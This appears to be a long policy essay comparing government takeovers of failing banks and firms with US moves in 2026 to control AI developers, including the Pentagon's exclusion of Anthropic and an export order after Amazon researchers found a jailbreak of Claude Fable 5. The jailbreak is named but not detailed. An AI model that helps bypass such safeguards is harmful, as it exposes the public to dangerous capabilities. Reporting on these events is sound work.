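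The Japanese state kept TEPCO in business so that it could pay for the damage from the Fukushima reactors, which were already beyond use. The British government took control of the Scunthorpe steelworks to stop its owner, Jingye, from shutting it down. The auditors estimated that the cost of the British intervention could pass £1.5 billion in 2028, excluding any compensation to Jingye and the cost of new furnaces.

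## How long takeovers lasted, and why

Governments that took over firms in 2008 had at least three earlier bank takeovers to learn from. The United States took almost seven years to sell its shares in Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank it rescued in 1984. Sweden nationalized Nordbanken in 1992 and still owned part of its successor in 2008. Japan gave up control of the Long-Term Credit Bank in 2000, after about sixteen months, but still held some of its shares in 2008. A minister who promised in 2008 that public ownership would be temporary could have known from Sweden's experience that the state might still own shares well over a decade later.

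### Continental Illinois, 1984 to 1991

Continental was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. It had grown quickly by lending to companies and had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Illinois law kept Continental from building a branch network, so it had few ordinary savers and depended on large deposits that it had to keep renewing. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy reached its foreign lenders, who withdrew more than $6 billion within weeks.

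The FDIC insured only about $3 billion of Continental's deposits, and the bank owed more than $30 billion to other depositors and creditors, including many small banks. On 17 May the FDIC promised that none of them would lose money. Regulators then spent two months looking for a bank to merge with Continental but found none. Possible buyers cited the bad loans and the lawsuits.

*Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company*, an official case study, describes the permanent rescue of September 1984. The FDIC took over loans on which borrowers owed $5.2 billion and, in return, assumed $3.5 billion of Continental's debt to the Federal Reserve. It also paid $1 billion for preferred shares, most of which would convert into 80% of the common stock when the FDIC sold them. The shares carried no voting rights until then, though the FDIC could veto directors. According to the FDIC's *Continental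 Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, the bank analyst David Cates took the lack of voting rights as a sign that the FDIC wanted to return the bank to private owners as soon as possible.

The rescue also settled in advance what the old shareholders would get. The FDIC could take one of their shares for every $20 it lost on the loans, and all of them if it lost more than $800 million. In October 1989, five years after the rescue, it took them all for a total of $403. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no such formula, and their shareholders were still arguing over what they should get eighteen years after those firms were taken over.

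Other banks disliked competing with a nationalized one, and Continental's own managers came to see state ownership as a handicap. The FDIC also wanted to sell, "but not at just any price". It sold shares in 1986, 1988, 1989 and 1991. The 1988 sale reduced its stake to less than half (Los Angeles Times, 1988), and the last block was 26% of the company (FDIC, 1991).

The shares earned the FDIC a profit of $200 million, plus $202 million in dividends. The agency lost much more on the loans, so the whole rescue cost $1.1 billion, or about 3.3% of the bank's assets. The FDIC still held a few of the loans in 1997.

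### Nordbanken, 1992 to 2013

Sweden nationalized Nordbanken during a banking crisis, after losses wiped out the bank's equity, according to BusinessDay's *Sweden raises $3.4 billion after selling remaining Nordea stake*. The state merged the sound parts of several failing banks into one and began reducing its holding in 1995. Nordbanken later merged with Finland's Merita and other Nordic lenders to form Nordea, which became the largest bank in the region, so the state's shares became a stake in a much bigger company.

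In 2006 Sweden's new centre-right government won parliament's backing for its plans to sell state companies. Peter Norman, the minister for financial markets, told The Local that the state's task was generally to set rules for business, "not to own and run companies". But the government did not begin its three sales of Nordea shares until 2011. The financial crisis had come in between, and in 2009 the state put new capital into the bank, as the Swedish National Debt Office's *Auction volumes in government bonds unchanged after sale of state assets* (2013) notes.

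In June 2013 the Swedish government cut its stake in Nordea from 13.4% to 7%, according to UNCTAD's *Sells 48 per cent of Government ownership in Nordea Bank* (2013). That September it sold the rest for 21.6 billion kronor, 4% below the market price. Euro Weekly News (2013) reported that the government was trailing in the polls before an election year and planned to use the money to reduce public debt. The Swedish National Audit Office's *The sales of state shares in Nordea* (2018) found that the government had handled the sales largely as a commercial seller would, with some flaws in planning and reporting.

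### The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, 1998 to 2025

The Long-Term Credit Bank lent to Japanese industry and collapsed under bad loans left over from the country's property and share boom. On 23 October 1998 the prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, announced its "temporary nationalization". He promised that the bank would operate normally, pay all its debts on time and keep lending to sound borrowers (Obuchi 1998, *Temporary Nationalization of the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, Ltd*). A public agency, the Deposit Insurance Corporation, took the bank's shares.

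In September 1999 the government chose a group led by the American investment firm Ripplewood to buy the bank. Officials expected to spend about ¥4 trillion of public money on the rescue. The finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, said the plan had assumed a burden on taxpayers from the beginning (The Japan Times' *Miyazawa defends use of public funds in LTCB sale* (1999)). On 1 March 2000 Ripplewood's group bought all the common shares for ¥1 billion and put about ¥120 billion of new capital into the bank (The Japan Times' *Consortium buys up all LTCB shares* (2000)).

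The state remained involved after the sale ended its control. Under the deal, the government agreed to put another $2.26 billion into the bank if the new owners kept lending to its troubled borrowers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In a First, Foreign Group Plans to Acquire Major Japanese Bank*. Two public bodies held preferred shares in return for public money provided in 1998 and 2000. The bank, renamed Shinsei, could not fully repay this money, and the financial group SBI took it over in 2021. SBI Shinsei Bank completed the repayment on 31 July 2025, when SBI bought the last preferred shares for about ¥230 billion, almost 27 years after the temporary nationalization.

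### Ten takeovers compared

The table lists the Belgian and Dutch parts of Fortis as separate cases. Control means a majority of the votes or shares, or the legal power to run the firm.

| Firm and takeover | Stated intention | End of control | Last stake sold | Public gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, September 1984 | sell, but not at any price | December 1988 | June 1991 | lost $1.1 billion |
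| Nordbanken, 1992 | full sale, a government aim by 2011 | after 1995, in steps | September 2013 | last 13.4% raised roughly 40 billion kronor |
| Long-Term Credit Bank, October 1998 | "temporary nationalization" | March 2000 | July 2025 | expected in 1999 to need ¥4 trillion |
| Northern Rock, February 2008 | "temporary public ownership" | January 2012, working bank | 2021, old loans | near break-even after borrowing costs, on a 2012 forecast |
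| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | control "until they are stabilized" | continues | none sold | received $110 billion more than it paid; claims about $355 billion |
| Fortis in Belgium, October 2008 | sell most to BNP Paribas | May 2009 | 5.7% of BNP Paribas left | ahead before interest |
| Fortis in the Netherlands, October 2008 | return to the market when responsible | 2023 | 20.7% of ABN AMRO left | about €0.3 billion ahead after interest, July 2026 |
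| Royal Bank of Scotland, late 2008 | quick return to private owners | 2022 | May 2025 | lost £10.5 billion before interest |
| TEPCO, July 2012 | cut votes below half after 2016 | continues | none sold | depends on a sale at about ¥5 trillion |
| British Steel, April 2025 | repeal the emergency law soon | continues | none sold | £555 million spent by June 2026 |

States gave up control within five years in four of the ten cases: Continental, the Long-Term Credit Bank, Northern Rock's working bank and the Belgian part of Fortis. But no state sold everything that quickly. In the five cases where the sales are finished, they took between almost seven and almost 27 years. Some states still held shares after giving up control because they had accepted them as payment, as Belgium did, or received them in return for money they put in at the sale, as Japan did. Measuring only to the last share sale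 therefore exaggerates how long governments stayed in charge.

### Exits across 37 countries

*The Long Shadow of the Global Financial Crisis* (Igan, Moussawi and colleagues, 2019), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), follows 1,114 financial institutions that received public support between 2007 and 2017. It records each government's purchases and sales of shares, debt and securities that combine features of both. The governments spent $1.6 trillion on direct support and gave $1.9 trillion in guarantees.

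By the end of 2017, fewer than a third of the governments that had intervened had sold all their stakes: Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Latvia, Sweden and Switzerland. Luxembourg, the smallest partner in the Fortis rescue, still owned 34% of its local bank, the same share as in 2009.

For the average institution, however, the exit was nearly complete. Governments had first taken stakes averaging 26% of a bank's equity, and only 2.6% remained. The two results are consistent because 707 of the institutions were American, and the main US bank rescue programme had recovered almost all the money it put into banks by 2013. A government could sell its stakes in dozens of small banks and still be counted as not having fully exited because it kept a stake in one large bank.

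Igan and colleagues then tested which banks the states left sooner. They compared the size of the public stake in each year with the bank's condition a year earlier and with economic conditions, after allowing for fixed differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in a given year. A return on assets one percentage point higher was associated with a public stake smaller by about 1.2% of the bank's equity. Stakes were also smaller in banks with more cash and other liquid assets, and larger where unemployment was high.

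The links with profits and with liquid assets held up among small and medium-sized banks. Among banks with more than $50 billion of assets, which are the most like the firms in the table, the two estimates had the same signs but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The sample had only about 400 yearly observations of large banks, compared with some 2,700 of the others, which may partly explain the difference. Public stakes in large banks were bigger when unemployment was high or the whole financial system was under stress. This is consistent with Sweden's decision in 2009 to buy more Nordea shares instead of selling.

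States also recovered loans faster than they sold shares, because a loan has a repayment date. Countries that sold slowly had weaker investment and less competition between banks, but Igan and colleagues do not claim that state ownership was the cause. A weak economy also makes bank shares harder to sell.

The study misses some of the longest periods of state control. It leaves out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its figures for individual banks do not track bad loans after a state moved them into a separate company, as Britain did with Northern Rock's.

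Laeven and Valencia (2012) compiled a database of systemic banking crises from 1970 to 2009. They found that direct public costs were lower in the crisis that began in 2007 than in earlier ones, which they credit to swift action, guarantees and support from government budgets and central banks. But the same measures added to public debt and to the losses governments might have to cover later. The database is less useful for measuring how long governments took to exit, because its method, as Igan and colleagues explain, does not separate shares that a state can later sell from money it gives to a bank.

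### Bad loans and ready buyers

In all four quick exits, the state kept or paid for at least part of the bad assets, so buyers did not have to guess how large the losses would be. The FDIC took Continental's worst loans, and Britain kept Northern Rock's old mortgages. Belgium took a share in the company that was to hold Fortis's risky credits, and Japan spent trillions of yen on its bank before selling it. At the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), where the bad assets stayed inside the bank and private shareholders shared the losses, the state kept its majority for more than thirteen years.

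Separating bad loans therefore seems to help a government give up control, though the state must still deal with the loans. The FDIC still had a few of Continental's loans thirteen years after the rescue, and Britain took thirteen years to sell the last of Northern Rock's. Other causes also kept governments in control for years. The Dutch state bought Fortis's Dutch bank without most of the group's risky credits, yet it kept a majority for fifteen years. It first had to separate and merge two banks, and it then waited for better share prices.

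Belgium was fastest because it agreed on a buyer the same weekend it bought the rest of the bank, though only one buyer was available.

Lawsuits have delayed exits when they threatened the sale itself or the value of the firm. Fortis's shareholders held up the Belgian sale for seven months by disputing the board's right to sell. Investors avoided RBS partly because nobody knew what its legal cases would cost. At Northern Rock, by contrast, the old shareholders were suing over compensation, so the government could sell the bank while their case was still before the European Court of Human Rights. Lawsuits explain only part of the delay at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were still in conservatorship five years after the Supreme Court upheld the profit sweep in 2021.

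### Keeping a firm by doing nothing

A takeover continues until the government acts to end it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the clearest example, because no law or contract requires their conservatorships to end. By contrast, the European Commission set a deadline for selling Northern Rock's working bank, and Britain sold it two years early.

Deadlines that governments set for themselves have been much weaker. Japan kept control of TEPCO after the review planned for 2016, and British ministers decided on the ownership of British Steel about a year later than officials had expected. The European Commission could hold Britain to its promise on Northern Rock because it had approved the public aid on that condition, but no outside body could make Japan sell TEPCO. Officials also expected Northern Rock to keep losing money, which added to the pressure from the deadline.

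A deadline is not always necessary either. Belgium and Japan sold their banks without one, but Belgium had a buyer and Japan had already accepted the cost.

### Losses, profits and blame

A sale makes an uncertain loss definite, which gives ministers a reason to wait. TEPCO fits this explanation well because the plan to pay for the clean-up depends on a share sale at about ¥5 trillion.

But other governments sold at a loss. Britain sold its first RBS shares at 330 pence each after paying about 500. The Dutch state sold ABN AMRO shares for well below its break-even price. Japan got ¥1 billion for the common shares of a bank that had absorbed thousands of times as much public money. Selling at a loss is probably easier if the government admitted at the start that there would be one. Miyazawa could say he had never promised taxpayers their money back, while Britain's Chancellor had to argue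 in 2015 that the price paid in 2008 no longer mattered.

Selling too cheaply also carries political risk. When Ripplewood's group later sold 32% of Shinsei to the public, it raised ¥220 billion, about ¥100 billion more than its entire investment, and still owned most of the bank. Critics called the group a "vulture fund" that had profited from a bank taxpayers had cleaned up, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. In the United States, the Resolution Trust Corporation closed 747 insolvent savings banks between 1989 and 1995. American politicians attacked it both for dumping assets and for selling them too slowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation*. The corporation recovered about 85% of the assets' value and then shut down.

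Governments may also keep a firm for the income it provides. As a group, the governments that Igan and colleagues studied received more in dividends and fees than they paid in interest on the money they had borrowed for the rescues. This gain was about 0.2% of their economic output over a decade, though only just over half the countries gained. But the FDIC sold Continental even though it had received dividends from it. RBS paid no ordinary dividend for the first ten years of state ownership, so income cannot explain why Britain stayed that long.

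Income is a better explanation for why the government kept control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, since it had a claim on nearly all their profits, not just a shareholder's portion. But income cannot be the original reason it stayed, because the companies were losing money from 2008 to 2011, when the government was already failing to agree on what should replace them.

Public guarantees can also make an exit harder, depending on who benefits from them. Continental's guarantee helped one bank against its competitors, who wanted the state to leave. The guarantee behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac helps banks, investors and home buyers across the mortgage market. Few businesses would gain from ending it, and many borrowers might pay more. This seems to explain the length of the American conservatorships better than lawsuits or bad loans, most of which the companies dealt with years ago.

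### An illustration of four approvals

Suppose that a state can end its takeover of a firm only when four parties agree: a finance ministry, a regulator, a legislature and a buyer. Each is willing in half of all years, independently of the others and of its own earlier decisions. The chance that all four are willing in a given year is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, so the average wait is sixteen years. Half of all waits would end within eleven years, but more than a quarter would last over twenty. Removing one of the four parties would halve the average to eight years.

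Each body in this example supports an exit at least as often as it opposes one. A sale can therefore be delayed for a long time even if no one plans to keep the firm, as long as enough people can block the sale.

The assumptions are unrealistic, and some make the estimated wait too long while others make it too short. In practice the bodies influence each other. Since 2021 an American president has been able to dismiss the director of FHFA, so the Treasury and FHFA are likely to agree more often than two independent bodies would. If all four bodies always gave the same answer, the average wait would be only two years.

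But governments keep the same view for years at a time. If all four bodies reconsidered only once every four years, the average wait would be about sixty years. A buyer's willingness depends on the price rather than on chance, and a seller in a hurry can offer a discount. A sale may not need the legislature's approval. With the Dutch bank, one minister decides when to sell, yet the state still took fifteen years to end its majority ownership, so needing fewer approvals does not guarantee a quick exit.

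### Higgs and the powers left behind

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued more broadly that government grows during a crisis and does not return to its earlier size or reach afterward, a pattern he called a ratchet. In his account, people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers whose costs are hard to see. It gives up some of these powers when the crisis passes, but new agencies survive, courts have approved the new powers, and people have become used to them.

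The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected to this kind of argument in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), writing mainly about civil liberties. They doubted that its supporters had shown why emergency powers would outlast the danger, and pointed out that American governments had often given up wartime restrictions.

The history of the FDIC partly supports both sides. In 1950 Congress let it put money into a failing bank that was essential to its community. The FDIC said it would use the power sparingly, and did not use it for about twenty years. It then rescued five banks this way between 1971 and 1980. From 1982 Congress required a bank to be essential only if rescuing it would cost more than liquidation, and two years later the FDIC used its wider power on Continental. The power had grown with use, as Higgs would have expected, but in 1991 Congress tried to limit it with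 a law intended to stop regulators from treating some banks as too big to fail.

In the takeovers since 2008, governments have reduced their holdings more reliably than their powers. Britain has sold all its shares in Northern Rock and RBS, but it kept a standing power to nationalize banks. In steel, ministers promised to repeal the emergency law of 2025 and then obtained a broader power to nationalize steel companies. Permanent rules can be stricter than improvised ones, however. Britain now requires a bank's shareholders and creditors to bear substantial losses before the Treasury can nationalize it.

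The US Treasury's emergency power to invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expired on time, but the contracts the Treasury signed under that power still give it a claim on the companies' profits.

### The limits of ten chosen cases

All ten cases are included because a takeover happened, and most became well known because they were large, expensive or slow, so they cannot show how long a typical rescue lasts. In 1980 the FDIC helped First Pennsylvania, another large bank, without taking it over, and the bank recovered and repaid all the money. A list of takeovers leaves out that rescue, as well as the hundreds of American banks that repaid public money by 2013.

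The cases also cannot show whether a takeover works better than letting a firm close, because none of these firms closed. In 1984 officials could not predict how many other banks would fail if Continental did, and nobody can observe it now. Firms that states take over are in worse condition than most. Igan and colleagues found that governments first took larger stakes in banks with less capital and lower profits. If such firms do badly afterwards, state ownership may not be the reason.

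Some of the durations are also incomplete, because three states are still in control and two others still own shares. An average of the finished cases would therefore leave out some of the longest. Five of the ten takeovers took place in 2008, when few private buyers had money, and the Royal Bank of Scotland and Fortis had bought ABN AMRO together. These cases are therefore more like repeated observations of one crisis than independent tests.

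The comparisons can still rule out claims that a state always stays for a particular reason. The British government kept its stake in RBS for years without receiving an ordinary dividend, and the Japanese government gave up control of the Long-Term Credit Bank quickly despite an enormous loss. There are too few cases to estimate how much sooner a government would leave if it set a deadline or moved the bad loans elsewhere.

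## Government moves to control AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used existing laws against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon excluded Claude from military contracts in March. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two new models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer for almost three weeks. Neither step involved buying shares, replacing managers or putting in public money. Politicians and writers also proposed that the state should own part or all of the leading AI companies, for reasons ranging from sharing their profits to rescuing them if they failed.

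### Forecasts from 2024

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would merge these companies' research into one state-led project, like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He expected AI to surpass human abilities soon and thought the government would have to take charge because of AI's military importance.

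Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought a single project was unlikely. They expected "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control through many partial measures and may never own the companies. They reasoned that the American government has long aimed to stay ahead of its rivals in military power and technology. Because private American companies build the most advanced AI, they expected officials to want more say over those companies as AI becomes more useful for weapons and cyberattacks. They expected the government to choose measures at each stage that are strong enough to meet the threat but still legally and politically possible.

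Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen kinds of measure, each of which can range from ordinary regulation to close control.

| Area | Kinds of measure |
|---|---|
| Management | monitoring daily operations; directing them; joint government projects |
| Operations | limits on research, on customers, on uses of the models and on computing power |
| Security | rules on staff, on secrecy of research, on cybersecurity and on containing models |
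| Money | public shareholdings; special rules on profits and taxes |

They gave practical reasons why the government would probably not fully nationalize the companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Taking over the whole supply chain would also mean buying the chip maker Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. American policymakers generally believed that private competition had put the country ahead in AI.

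These obstacles matter less in an emergency. Britain passed a law to nationalize Northern Rock within days and took control of the Scunthorpe steelworks in a single day. A government that thought AI would decide the country's future might also find a way around the cost and the lawsuits. Cheng and Katzke accepted that this could happen but doubted that ownership would add much if the government already had the kinds of control it wanted.

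### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that his company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

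On 24 February 2026 Amodei met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would keep it out of military contracts. They also threatened to use the software anyway under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the government direct private production for national defense.

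Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. But the Pentagon was more consistent than he suggested, since it could find Claude very useful and still worry about relying on a supplier that might refuse a particular operation.

The Pentagon carried out its threat to exclude Anthropic. Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February, and the company received formal notice on 4 March. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

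In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the exclusion applied only to work on the department's own contracts and left most of Anthropic's customers unaffected. But Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

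| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | a section of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create a risk | an adversary's | any person's |
| Early ruling | for Anthropic, 26 March | for the Pentagon, 8 April |
| Main ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August | for the Pentagon, 25 September |

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second challenge, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court combined the two cases.

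The California court ruled in August that the designation was invalid under the military code. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court permanently blocked that designation.

A month later, the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law, two to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a refusal during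 an operation would lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

The majority also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before an exclusion, but the judges considered this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

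The ruling could matter to other AI developers because it covers how a company trains its model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges still thought the training itself could limit what the military could do. By that reasoning, the Pentagon may have grounds to exclude a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests, even if the developer can no longer access the model.

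On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

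Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company said it had the government's explicit approval.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon went to Bessent because he was already involved in plans for large American banks to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

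On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amodei argued on the calls that Amazon had found only a narrow weakness.

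Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

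The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. It cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Press reports gave the jailbreak as the main reason. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

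Accounts differ on whether the government ordered the shutdown. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) says the Commerce Department ordered a global suspension. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described disabling the models for everyone as the "net effect" of the order.

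CADE is right that the letter left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic chose to cut them off as well because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. But if Anthropic's account of the 1 p.m. call is accurate, the government had already demanded a complete shutdown that afternoon, and it got one without ordering it in writing.

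Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organizations whose staff it could check, but this would have been difficult to arrange in an evening under threat of criminal penalties. Many of Anthropic's own employees were also foreign nationals who needed the models for their work.

### The dispute over the weakness

Anthropic said Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models, including some from competitors, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's reaction was far out of proportion to the research, and that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI models.

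A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. A senior official described the controls as a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

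Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to call the problem small. Moussouris's view supports Anthropic's account, but she relied on a report the company had given her. Officials had only a day to judge whether the bypass could give users access to the model's more dangerous abilities, so their wish for a short pause was understandable.

The danger doesn't explain why the restriction depended on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a British hospital that posed no threat lost access. Export law was probably the quickest tool available, but it was designed to control who receives a technology, not to test whether it is safe.

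### The return of the models, 13 June to 1 July

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. They met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks ended with the controls still in place, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that both models were still offline on 22 June, correcting its earlier claim that Fable 5 was back.

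On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Around 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

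The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

Anthropic published more detailed commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
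- The company will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, the shutdown is harder to justify.

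### Control without an established process

The June order combined several measures that Cheng and Katzke had described. It limited Anthropic's customers, restricted its staff and led to the withdrawal of two products. This evidence supports their forecast of control without ownership. But they also expected the government to avoid hindering American AI research, and the order kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the company's best models for two weeks.

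The Commerce Department needed no new law, and one official could impose and lift the controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not legally have to. By contrast, British ministers needed Parliament to pass an emergency law before they could take control of British Steel.

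Critics objected more to the lack of a process than to the idea of government control. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent procedure set out in law. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, said the intervention felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that the country needed an agency with enough technical skill to examine companies closely.

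Toner also suggested assessing each company's most capable models about every three months. She thought governments should not check models mainly at their public release. Companies want to launch quickly, so any test at that point is likely to be rushed, and people inside a company can misuse a model before its release.

An administration official said any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The written controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, but this expectation applied to the whole industry and had no end date. As with the emergency powers Higgs described, companies may adapt to the practice before Congress votes on it.

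The shutdown also affected people outside the United States. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the shutdown tested foreign users' dependence much less than closing the company would have.

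### Proposals for public ownership

On 5 June, a week before the export order, President Donald Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for public ownership on similar grounds a few days earlier, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Supporters of such plans want the public to share in the wealth AI creates. Some would put the shares in a national investment fund, and others would pay taxpayers a dividend from the companies' revenue.

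Buying such shares would be expensive. Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion, so a tenth of the company would cost more than $90 billion, nearly half as much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew from the Treasury. If the government took the shares without paying, existing investors would bear the cost and would probably sue. With a minority stake, the government would also have little say over how the company trained or released its models, unless it negotiated special rights.

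In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors abandoned the companies. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the business may never make a lasting profit. A new model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and open-source and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

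Under their plan, the state would split each company in two. Public research laboratories, overseen by Congress, would develop the models. Local or regional utilities would run the data centers and charge regulated prices, as public water and power companies do. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. Schneier and Sanders think public laboratories could cooperate instead of each training ever larger models to impress investors, and could publish more of their work. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

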